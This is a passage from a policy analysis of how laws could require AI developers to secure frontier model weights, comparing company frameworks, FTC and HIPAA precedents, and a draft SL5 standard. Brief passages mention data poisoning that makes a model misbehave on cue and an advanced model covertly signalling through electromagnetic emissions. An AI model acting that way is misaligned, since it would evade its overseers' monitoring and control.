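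Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. At that threshold, it wants safeguards against insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats. It reported in April 2026 that it had launched the research projects. It publishes further targets in a roadmap and describes them as public goals it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

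The reason it gives is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protection would set the pace. The argument has some force for theft, because a spy who can take an equally good model from a careless rival gains little from stealing Anthropic's. But it fails for the company with the best model, because there is no substitute to steal. Anthropic accepts this, and has promised to delay development if needed when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate research. Companies rarely have clear evidence about each other's unreleased models, so the promise may seldom apply.

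Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the old policy with getting ASL-3 built and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But he argues that Anthropic has now basically given up hard commitments, that it had changed requirements when they were inconvenient, and that it was not preparing early enough for ASL-4. He is right about the commitments. The new policy also shows how a developer can get around the state disclosure laws by stating a target as a goal, which it can then miss without breaking its framework.

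### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise identifies the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. OpenAI set out its security requirements in its *Preparedness Framework*. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on managing security risk and risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four dangers that the EU code singles out.

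| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 |
| What triggers more security | Capability or usage thresholds | "Critical capability levels" | "High" and "Critical" capability |
| RAND levels | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the industry, for novel weapons and automated research | In version 3.0 (September 2025), about SL2 for help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for greatly accelerating AI research, SL4 for automating it | None; lists its own security requirements |
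| If rivals do less | No unilateral promise to follow the industry recommendations | In 2025, adoption could depend on what other developers did | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework called for roughly SL2 protection against theft of a model that gave serious help with biological weapons. Anthropic applied most of SL3 to a model that might have crossed a similar threshold. Both companies could defend their choice, but a regulator that accepted each company's own scale would allow different levels of protection for models that pose much the same danger.

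All three companies also leave themselves room to do less if their rivals do less. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of that excuse, at least among the companies it covered.

### Compute or capability as the trigger

A developer has to plan a training run's computation in advance, so it can know before training whether a rule with a compute threshold will apply. Regulators can also roughly check the figure from the number of chips and the length of the run. The weakness of a compute threshold is that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. Anthropic's explanation of its research threshold uses an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in one year would take about 3.3 × 10^25 the next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, so a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would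 soon fail to cover models with that ability.

Capability is closer than compute to what a legislature cares about, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold. It adds that the frontier shifts with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. This makes testing harder, because a thief can give a stolen model new tools or train it further. Testers have to try at least as hard as a thief would to bring out the model's capabilities.

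Companies can struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that it had run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating a model's abilities was low. By February 2026, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

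The definition of a threshold can be hard to settle. Anthropic treats the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI contributes to a doubling in the rate of progress. In July 2026 it clarified that, under the second test, the threshold would not be crossed if AI dramatically sped up progress but other causes slowed it enough to keep the overall rate the same.

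That may be a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but it is a poor trigger for weight security. A thief who took such a model would get all of its research ability. The slowdown at Anthropic, perhaps from a shortage of chips, would not make the stolen copy less useful to a rival with plenty of chips.

The developer also runs the tests, interprets them and pays for the security that a bad result requires. If the evidence is ambiguous and one answer costs hundreds of millions of dollars, even people acting in good faith will tend to look harder for reasons to give the other answer. Brundage and colleagues (2026) conclude that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of independent verification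 and the lack of defined acceptable risks among the gaps in regulation.

The two triggers work best together. Compute is known early and hard to dispute, so it can determine which developers must test their models. The test results can then determine how much protection each model needs. The EU system already works roughly like this. The combination would still miss a small specialised model trained with less compute than the threshold, so a regulator would need the power to add it to the list of covered models after seeing what it can do.

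### When the model is ready before its defences

Security takes time to build. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, when many of the measures were already in place, and activated the standard seven months later. In May 2025 Thiergart said the SL5 task force aimed to make SL5 available to American laboratories within three years. The example below assumes 18 months for a level between ASL-3 and SL5.

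Suppose a developer starts training a model on 1 January 2027 and finishes on 1 May. Tests on 1 June show that the model can replace the experts needed to design a new biological weapon, so the developer needs the next security level.

| When the developer starts building the next level | When it is ready | Time the finished weights go underprotected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027, after the tests | 1 December 2028 | 19 months |
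| 1 January 2027, when training starts | 1 July 2028 | 14 months |
| 1 November 2025 | 1 May 2027, when training ends | None |
| 1 July 2025 | 1 January 2027, when training starts | None, including during training |

Postponing the release would not solve the problem, because the weights exist once training ends. The developer could delete them and lose the whole investment. More realistically, it could encrypt them, split the keys among several people and keep the only copies offline. This is much quicker to set up than a secure system for a model in daily use, but the developer would have to stop using the model, possibly while competitors caught up.

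A warning threshold set below the dangerous one could give a company time to prepare. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with algorithmic efficiency. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold buffer lasts a little under ten months, and an 18-month lead would need a 27-fold buffer. If progress doubled, which Anthropic defines as two years' growth in one, the sixfold buffer would last about five months, and an 18-month lead would need a 729-fold buffer.

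No one can forecast a model's abilities that far ahead with much confidence. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that one set of tests was not designed to establish even the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate how further scaling would affect test results. Faster AI research therefore shortens the warning time at the same time as models become more valuable to steal.

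Under SB 1047, the developer in the example would have needed suitable defences before training began on 1 January 2027. It would have had to start work on them in July 2025, when it could base its plans only on earlier models. If it had made an honest but wrong forecast, it could have argued that its protections were reasonable at the time. It would have had to reconsider them at the yearly re-evaluation, perhaps months after the tests.

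The EU code considers expected as well as current capabilities, and would let the developer begin training with weaker defences if the full set was ready by 1 May 2027. This costs less than SB 1047's approach and also depends on the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities. If that forecast was wrong, the code would require the developer to stop using or developing the model until the risk was acceptable, but the finished weights would still exist. The dispute over whether the AI Act applies before a model reaches the market makes that period even harder to police.

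A statute could close most of the gap by adding two requirements. Before training, developers would have to write down what abilities they expect the model to have and which security level those abilities would need, so that a regulator could compare the forecast with the result. A model that crossed a threshold early would have to stay offline until its security met the required level. The second requirement would give developers a strong reason to build security in advance, since any delay would keep them from using their best model.

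### Government hazard levels

A company's thresholds have no legal force unless the company puts them in a document that a law makes binding. The November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have the federal government set the thresholds instead. The text, hosted by The Washington Sun, names no author or sponsor, so its support in Congress is unclear.

NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and check them against real incidents. Independent federal examiners would work inside the leading developers while models were being built, much as Pentagon staff oversee work in weapons factories. They would have full access to facilities and models, and test whether the safeguards matched each model's risk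 and protected the model from theft.

Those examiners are the most valuable part of the plan for weight security. No American state can send inspectors into a laboratory under its disclosure law, and the EU's AI Office will probably rely mostly on documents. An examiner on the premises could check whether two people really approve each export of weights and see test results during training rather than read about them after release.

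The nuclear comparison is limited because a developer learns what its model can do only by training it. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from an accident could spread, both of which an operator can work out before opening. A closer comparison is an experiment that might make a pathogen more dangerous, where the laboratory has to choose its containment before it knows the result. The proposal does not specify which level applies during training, or what happens if a model crosses into a higher level before the safeguards are ready. Unless the agencies assigned levels based on forecasts of what a model will be able to do, the developer in the example above would still have 19 months of weak protection.

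Letting companies set their own thresholds has advantages. They know their models best, and they can revise thresholds faster than an agency that has to consult several departments. Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds within three months as it found problems with them. It also came to regard fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid", and now prefers that a developer argue why the risk is low. But companies can also weaken their commitments quickly, as the exclusion of insiders and the February 2026 rewrite show.

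AI companies and their critics hold fairly similar views on who should have the final say on safety standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. Anthropic's policy accepts that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a safety case and whether it was good enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control.

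There is still disagreement about how specific the rules should be. The government is better placed to define the dangerous abilities and the class of attacker that developers must defend against for each one. These are judgements about public risk, and the companies already differ on them and have a financial interest in the outcome. Developers know how their systems run, so they are better placed to propose the controls. Examiners would then have to check both the controls and the tests of the model's abilities, because a developer that underestimates its model can meet every requirement of a security level that is too low.

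## Reasonable security or a list of controls

American regulators have tried both general security duties and lists of named measures on hotels, medical laboratories, lenders and hospitals. That record shows fairly well how each approach would work for model weights.

The rules on weights differ in what they specify. SB 1047 named the attackers but left the measures to "reasonable" judgement. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires "adequate" protection without defining the attackers or the measures. The EU code of practice adds much of the detail, listing measures and describing the criminals a developer must be able to stop, including their team size and budget. The Pentagon's 110 controls are the most specific, but NIST wrote them for documents. The state disclosure laws specify what a developer must publish and when, but let each company write its own security rule. The FRONTIER Act would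 let an agency choose between a general duty and a list of controls.

### The case for each

A general duty adapts without new legislation and covers whatever a list leaves out. Congress accepted this argument in 1914, when it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), now the main federal consumer protection agency, and banned "unfair" methods of competition without listing them. A Senate committee had considered a list but concluded that if the law named 20 practices, people could invent others. The same reasoning applies to data security, because people who steal data are at least as able to invent new methods.

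A list of controls is clear in advance and easy to audit, and it also helps staff win arguments inside the company. Suppose a security engineer wants to add multi-factor authentication to a research tool and the researchers say it will slow them down. The engineer can settle the matter quickly if the law names that measure, but if the law requires reasonable security, the researchers can argue, perhaps correctly, that the tool is low-risk.

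Courts and regulators have dealt with the main weakness of each approach. A general duty can be unclear, and a company can follow a list of controls and still be insecure.

### Wyndham: a general duty without a rulebook

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham noticed the second intrusion only after two months, when customers complained about charges. The FTC sued in 2012 under its general power over unfair business practices. Wyndham replied that no rule had specified which security measures the law required.

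A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015. By then the statute defined an unfair practice as one that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. The court treated this as a cost-benefit test, which compares the likelihood and size of the harm at a given level of security with the cost of stronger security. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful, even if the law leaves some close calls.

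Wyndham's case did not seem close. The FTC's complaint alleged missing controls rather than weak ones: no firewall at critical points in the network, no encryption for some customer files, and no requirement that some users ever change factory-set passwords. The FTC had published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of these practices. The court also saw no basis for Wyndham's claim that a business cannot treat customers unfairly when the business is itself a victim of criminals. A developer whose model weights were stolen by a foreign intelligence service would probably try the same defence.

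The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether Wyndham's security had failed the test. It is still good evidence that a legislature can impose a general duty without specifying the measures. But the FTC's guidebook and earlier complaints had given companies something close to an informal list. Nobody has published a comparable record of enforcement on model weights, so the first developer to face such a case would have much less guidance.

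### LabMD: an order no judge could apply

LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer, had a smaller breach. Around 2005, someone broke company policy by installing LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A data security company downloaded the file in 2008, offered to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to receive the file. In 2016 the FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and ordered it to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

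In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit struck down the FTC's data security order against LabMD. The judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that negligent data security could be an unfair practice, so the ruling did not disturb the general duty. They objected that the order did not tell the company how to comply, even though breaking it could lead to penalties of up to $41,484 per violation, or per day.

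The court imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme must include some measure, x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The order doesn't mention x, so the judge cannot choose between them. If the judge sides with the FTC anyway and x proves insufficient, the FTC can return to ask for y and then z, until the court is in effect running the company. The judges suggested that a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce.

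Under the two rulings, a legislature can impose a general duty and a court can decide afterwards whether a company met it, but an order about future conduct has to name specific measures. The last point would have affected SB 1047, under which California's Attorney General could have sought an injunction before any theft. California's courts don't have to follow the Eleventh Circuit, but an injunction to adopt "reasonable protections" would have invited the same objection. To avoid it, the state would have had to ask for specific measures, such as two approvals for every export of weights, and so write a list of controls for each company it sued.

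The FTC's orders have become more specific. The law firm Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) warned that most of the agency's existing data-security orders had wording similar to the LabMD order's, which put their enforceability in doubt. IAPP's *The FTC's rapidly evolving standards for MFA* dates the first appearance of multi-factor authentication in an FTC enforcement action to the 2019 Equifax case, a year after the LabMD ruling.

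### Why the FTC rewrote its rule for lenders

The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers mortgage brokers, car dealers that arrange loans, tax preparers and other financial businesses that banking regulators don't oversee. The version in force from 2003 resembled SB 1047's security clause. The rule required administrative, technical and physical safeguards "appropriate" to the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. In 2021 the FTC kept that general duty and added specific subjects that every security programme must address, including access controls, encryption, multi-factor authentication and logs of user activity.

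The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) attributes the change partly to a difference in supervision. Banks follow more flexible guidelines, but examiners regularly judge whether their security is good enough. The FTC cannot examine every company it regulates, so each company must be able to tell from the rule alone what to do.

By the FTC's reasoning, California, New York and Illinois have the greatest need for a list of controls because they have no inspectors in the laboratories, yet none of their AI laws contains one. The same reasoning suggests that a general duty could work much better for frontier AI than it did for lenders, because there are few enough developers for examiners to visit them all. An examiner who had seen every laboratory could tell a developer what "reasonable" meant before a theft occurred.

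Cisco, the network equipment company, made the most serious objection to naming specific controls. It told the FTC that multi-factor authentication was good practice at the time but might become outdated, and that companies could then satisfy the rule with inadequate protection. The FTC answered that its definition required only more than one kind of proof of identity, a principle unlikely to become obsolete soon, and that it would amend the rule if necessary.

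The first half of that answer is convincing. The promise to amend is less so, because the FTC asked for comments on the old rule in September 2016 and published the new one in December 2021. A list of controls for weights that took five years to revise could miss several generations of models.

A list of controls for a whole industry also tends to require only what most of the industry can manage. Some commenters wanted the FTC to require encryption of data while it is in use, but the FTC refused because too few companies had adopted the technology. Confidential computing, the form of this encryption that would matter for weights, is an SL4 measure in RAND's scheme. Frontier developers can afford security measures that smaller businesses, such as pawnbrokers, can't.

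A clear rule can also have weak consequences. The law firm Kelley Drye's *GLBA Safeguards Gets a Makeover* notes that violations of the Safeguards Rule, unlike violations of other FTC rules, do not carry civil penalties.

### The stalled revision for hospitals

The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, falls between a general duty and a list of controls. It divides its measures into "required" and "addressable". An organisation may decide that an addressable measure is not reasonable for it, record why, and use an equivalent where that makes sense. In January 2025 the health department proposed a revision that would abolish this distinction and make multi-factor authentication mandatory, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. The revision would also require encryption, annual penetration tests and network segmentation, according to Fierce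 Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

The Department of Health and Human Services has not finished revising the HIPAA Security Rule. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* reports that the expected date has moved from May 2026 to July 2027 and that the government now classes the revision as a "long-term action".

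The proposal would keep its list current by requiring encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations". The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), from a trade group for makers of health-record software, objects that the proposal doesn't name the standards or the sources. This wording avoids Cisco's problem but brings back the uncertainty that the list was supposed to remove. The uncertainty would be worse for weights because there is no settled standard to refer to.

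Even a simple control needs interpretation. Since November 2025, New York's financial regulator has required multi-factor authentication for all user access to all information systems. Herring points out in *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs* that the regulator has since had to publish unusually detailed guidance on the requirement.

### One stolen password under four regimes

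Suppose a developer sells access to a frontier model through its own servers and keeps the weights private. Training compute cost $100 million. The company uses multi-factor authentication almost everywhere but overlooked an old research tool that can read and copy the weight files. A contractor who maintains the tool types her password into a fake login page. The thief logs in as her and copies the weights, which nobody has yet misused. The company has signed the EU code, published the framework that California requires, and won a defence contract. Suppose also that SB 1047 had become law.

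| Regime | Who must prove the case | What they must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California's Attorney General | That the protections were not reasonable for this model's risks; for a fine, also harm, theft of property or an imminent threat to public safety | The state probably wins an order to fix the login; a fine of up to $10 million if weights count as property or the threat is imminent |
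| EU AI Act and code | The European Commission | That protection was inadequate, through intent or negligence; a missing measure with no equivalent substitute is strong evidence | Probably a violation; a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| State disclosure laws (only California's is in force) | The Attorney General | That the company broke its own framework or made a misleading statement about its compliance | Up to $1 million if the framework promised multi-factor authentication for all access to weights; probably nothing if it promised "strong controls" |
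| Defence contract rules | The Department of War, or the Justice Department for a false claim | That the tool was on a system holding controlled military information; for triple damages, that the company knowingly claimed a control it lacked | Probably nothing, because the weights are likely to be on another network |

Under SB 1047, the state would have an easier task than the FTC had in the LabMD opinion's hypothetical case. Multi-factor authentication is part of RAND's lowest security level, so an expert would struggle to argue credibly that a tool that can copy the weights does not need it. The company's best defence would be that one oversight does not make a good programme unreasonable. A judge might accept that if the tool only opened a staff calendar, but would be less likely to when it can copy the weights.

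In Europe the parties would have much less to argue about. The code lists multi-factor authentication twice, once for the company's network and once for the people and software that can reach the weights, as the Future of Life Institute's edition shows. A developer that deliberately chose another method should have explained it in its report to the AI Office, so a missing explanation would suggest that nobody had noticed the gap. The company could still argue that its overall protection was "adequate", because the legal duty is in the Act and the code is voluntary.

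The oddest outcome comes from California's current law, under which two companies could leave the same tool unprotected and lose their weights in the same way, but only the one that had promised more security would have broken the law.

The main advantage of a list is that it can expose a gap before a theft. An auditor working from the EU code would ask for every interface that reaches the weights and check that each requires a second authentication factor. The company's inventory might omit the forgotten tool, but the code's six-monthly access review might still find it. An auditor asked whether security is reasonable overall could easily write a favourable report without checking the tool. SB 1047 would have reduced this difference by requiring each developer to write its own protocol in terms an outsider could check.

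### When the company has ticked the box

Suppose instead that the tool did have multi-factor authentication, but the contractor also typed the one-time code into the fake page and the thief used it within seconds. The company would have complied with the listed measure and still lost the weights. Stronger methods exist, such as physical security keys that won't work on a fake site, but the IAPP article stresses that even "phishing-resistant" methods only reduce the risk.

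In this version of the theft, a general duty is clearly more useful than a list, because a regulator with only a list could do little. Under SB 1047, the state could argue that weights this valuable needed physical keys, which RAND puts at SL2. The EU could make a similar argument, because the code's list is a minimum and the developer must also be able to stop a well-funded criminal group.

The case would be harder for everyone if instead the login had been as strong as possible, but the thief had taken over the contractor's computer after she logged in and the tool had let one account copy all the weights without a second person's approval. Neither the EU's list nor the Pentagon's top certification tier requires that approval. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could point out that Anthropic requires it. The company could answer that other developers do not, or that nobody knows whether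 they do.

### Why "what others do" is a weak benchmark

In older industries, common practice is fairly easy to establish. When the FTC defended its requirement for multi-factor authentication, it could point to affordable products and to many organisations that already used the method without much disruption. A court judging a lender's security can compare it with that of thousands of other lenders.

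A frontier AI developer can be compared with very few other companies, and SB 1047 would have narrowed the group further, to developers of "comparably powerful models". The company with the most capable model might have had one peer or none.

Frontier developers also keep their security practices secret, often for good reason. Anthropic, for example, has described only a few of its ASL-3 controls in any detail. Under the final text from the California Legislature, the Attorney General could have requested every developer's unredacted protocol and compared them, but each developer would have seen only redacted versions of its rivals' protocols. A company trying to comply could not have known in advance how its security compared with theirs. It might have learned what its rivals did only in court, if the judge allowed it to see the evidence. Most specialists who could testify about normal practice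 would be current or former employees of the same few companies.

American courts can reject an industry's common practice as inadequate when the missing precaution is cheap and its value obvious. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, although most tug operators did not supply them. Multi-factor authentication is a similarly cheap and obvious precaution. For expensive measures such as confidential computing across thousands of chips, on which RAND's experts disagreed, a court would probably defer to what other laboratories do.

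### The trouble with counting breaches

The FTC based its 2021 rewrite of the Safeguards Rule on written comments and a workshop with about 20 security experts. Industry groups mostly opposed the new requirements, while consumer groups, academics and security experts generally supported them. This kind of evidence can show that multi-factor authentication stops many attacks, but it does not by itself show that a law requiring it reduces breaches, because companies may not comply. Some defence contractors, for example, have claimed controls they did not have.

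Counting thefts before and after a new rule can mislead, because a good rule also helps companies notice them. Suppose thieves succeed 100 times a year and companies notice 30 of the thefts. A new rule cuts the thefts to 50, and its logging requirement raises the share that companies notice from 30 to 60 percent. The number of known thefts is still 30, so the rule appears to have achieved nothing.

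There are too few known thefts of model weights to show statistically whether a law works. If ten developers each had a one-in-ten chance of a known theft each year, there would be about one a year. If a law halved that rate, it would take decades to distinguish the improvement from luck. Regulators will have to rely on less direct evidence, such as how often hired attackers get through, or how many interfaces to the weights an auditor finds without a listed control.

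### Defaults that a company can depart from

The more promising designs combine the two approaches. The EU code lets a developer replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Similarly, the current text of the Safeguards Rule, eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*, requires multi-factor authentication unless the company's designated security officer has approved "reasonably equivalent or more secure" controls in writing.

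Under a pure reasonableness standard, the state has to show that leaving out a measure was careless, whereas a default requires the company to explain why its alternative is as good. The FTC thought the formal decision to use an alternative was valuable in itself, because without one a company would be much more likely to skip encryption with nothing in its place, or without the responsible officer knowing, much like the case of the forgotten research tool.

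These designs differ in how well a substitute control must protect. CTIA, a telecoms trade group, asked the FTC to accept "effective alternative" controls in place of multi-factor authentication. The agency refused because it thought any alternative should protect at least as well. It does accept effective alternatives to encryption when a company finds encryption infeasible. HIPAA's "addressable" measures allow even more discretion, which the health department now wants to remove. For model weights, the FTC's test for multi-factor authentication seems right for basic measures, because a developer that can train a frontier model has no good reason to protect its logins less well than the FTC requires of a tax preparer.

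The other important difference is who reads the justification. Under the Safeguards Rule, it stays in the company's files unless the FTC investigates, and companies complained that investigators would second-guess it after a breach. Under the EU code, the company sends it to the AI Office around the time of a model's release, when a weak argument can still be challenged and corrected. This is an advantage if the office has enough specialists.

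Some American states give businesses a legal benefit for following a list of security controls. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits over breaches of personal data if its security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's SP 800-171. Businesses can choose whether to follow a framework, and those that do have more certainty about what a court will accept.

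A law like that for weights would have a serious flaw today, because the recognised lists leave out some of the most useful protections. A developer could follow SP 800-171, let one administrator copy the weights without anyone else's approval, and then cite its compliance as a defence in court. The EU handles this better by treating its code as a way to demonstrate compliance but not as conclusive proof. American lawmakers who want to offer legal protection could presume that a developer following a list acted reasonably, and let the state rebut that presumption by showing that the developer knew of a gap and left it open.

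## Whether a legal minimum can hold against state attackers

A law can only require defences that somebody knows how to build. Critics of SB 1047 objected that nobody can keep a patient state out of a network, and the leading AI companies do not yet claim to be able to. The fullest public account of what this would take is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit that Thiergart co-leads. It is a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, written with help from security staff at the leading laboratories, government specialists and data centre operators. The first version, dated March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

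### What the top level requires

The draft is written for defense against RAND's OC5 attacker, using access that a state has built up over decades. It is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a company's best model may be worth more for doing research than as a product, which gives rival governments a strong reason to steal or sabotage it.

The company would do all work on its protected models on a network with no outside connection. On that network, the machines that handle the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. An enclave would run only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave it, and anything too large to send at that speed would have to leave on encrypted disks.

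The buildings follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret material. They have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding around the racks that process the weights cuts escaping radio signals to a ten-billionth of their power, because a capable state can extract information from a computer's emissions. An advanced model might also vary those emissions to communicate covertly.

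Only staff in the top tier of a five-tier vetting scheme may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Applicants fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company rescreens top-tier staff every 13 months and restricts what they may do after they leave.

Suitable chips may be the hardest part to obtain. They must keep the weights unreadable even to someone who controls the surrounding server or physically attacks the chip, and current products do not fully meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs do not claim to resist physical attack. Chipmakers have to build in the missing features from the start, so a developer must ask for them years ahead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also calls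 for new hardware to protect weights because today's confidential computing is not enough for the most sensitive national security uses.

The draft requires the company to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, such as training examples that make a model misbehave on cue. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated adversaries and that the problem needs research breakthroughs. A legislature that made the draft compulsory would therefore be requiring something that nobody can yet do.

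### The cost in sales and research speed

The draft also conflicts with how AI companies make money. It requires an isolated network with nothing the public can reach, so a law imposing it on every frontier model would in effect ban selling access to those models over the internet. But RAND's 2024 outline of SL5 exempted weights in production use from the isolated network. A legislature could avoid the problem by applying the strictest rules only to models that a company keeps for its own research.

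Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how much research would slow, but the slowdown would fairly clearly come from researchers being unable to write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Every script would need testing and signing first. If that took two hours, someone who now tries ten small changes in a working day could try about four. The rules are looser outside the enclaves, where AI models could run experiments in confined environments.

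The rules would disrupt training one model across several sites even more, because the sites must constantly exchange updates that can be as large as the model. The drafters say such training may be infeasible under their rules. Their one workaround, which is speculative, is for the sites to exchange updates once a day on physical disks.

The task force does not expect companies to accept all this now, but it wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Lawmakers could usefully adopt this idea by requiring developers to do the slow work (suitable buildings, chip features, a vetted group of staff) without yet requiring them to work under the full rules. This would cost a lot of money but take up much less research time than the full rules would. The main weakness is the date. According to the draft, OpenAI expects automated researchers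 by 2028, so the models that most need SL5 could arrive before it is ready.

### How far the leading companies are from it

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to protect against criminals and insiders. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the paper that this was "well below what you need" against a state such as China. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report.

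Anthropic disputed the paper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise rating, since an outsider could easily miss a control or overestimate one. But it hardly affects the main point, because Anthropic itself wrote in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown flaws. The company added that no frontier developer met that standard.

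In May 2025 Thiergart thought most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If the new ratings are about right, the two leading companies have moved up about one level in 19 months. At that pace they would reach SL5 in early 2030, but progress will probably slow because each level is harder than the one before.

### What thieves are known to have taken

No government has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The known losses, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, were leaks that began with people who had received copies legitimately. The documented thefts from leading AI companies involved other secrets.

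The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from staff discussions. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

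China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes trial evidence that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about its AI technology to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. He was also negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the trade secret counts but found no proof that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized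 and feeble". In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four related investment entities, while Ding appealed.

The judge's description should worry security staff because a disorganised thief managed to copy files from one of the world's largest technology companies for almost a year.

The most recent case is still before the courts. *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a sophisticated recorder in a San Francisco office around 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and the company dismissed him, according to *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (Associated Press, 2026). *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (Borja, 2026) describes a later filing in which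 prosecutors allege that he had dozens of recordings of trade secret discussions and was in frequent contact with the Saudi government.

These cases do not show that weights are safe, because they include only thefts that somebody noticed and made public, and a state that copied a model would try to prevent both. If one successful theft in ten became public, there would still be a 59 percent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that the public had heard of none after five thefts. The three states with disclosure laws do not require companies to report a theft that has injured nobody. The cases show that insiders steal secrets from AI companies and that some thefts take months or years to come out, but they cannot show how many weights are already in foreign hands.

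Attempted attacks are easier to document than successful ones. Anthropic reports in its stock market filing that people using false identities have applied for its jobs and that it expects more to do so (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

### Why a list of controls ages

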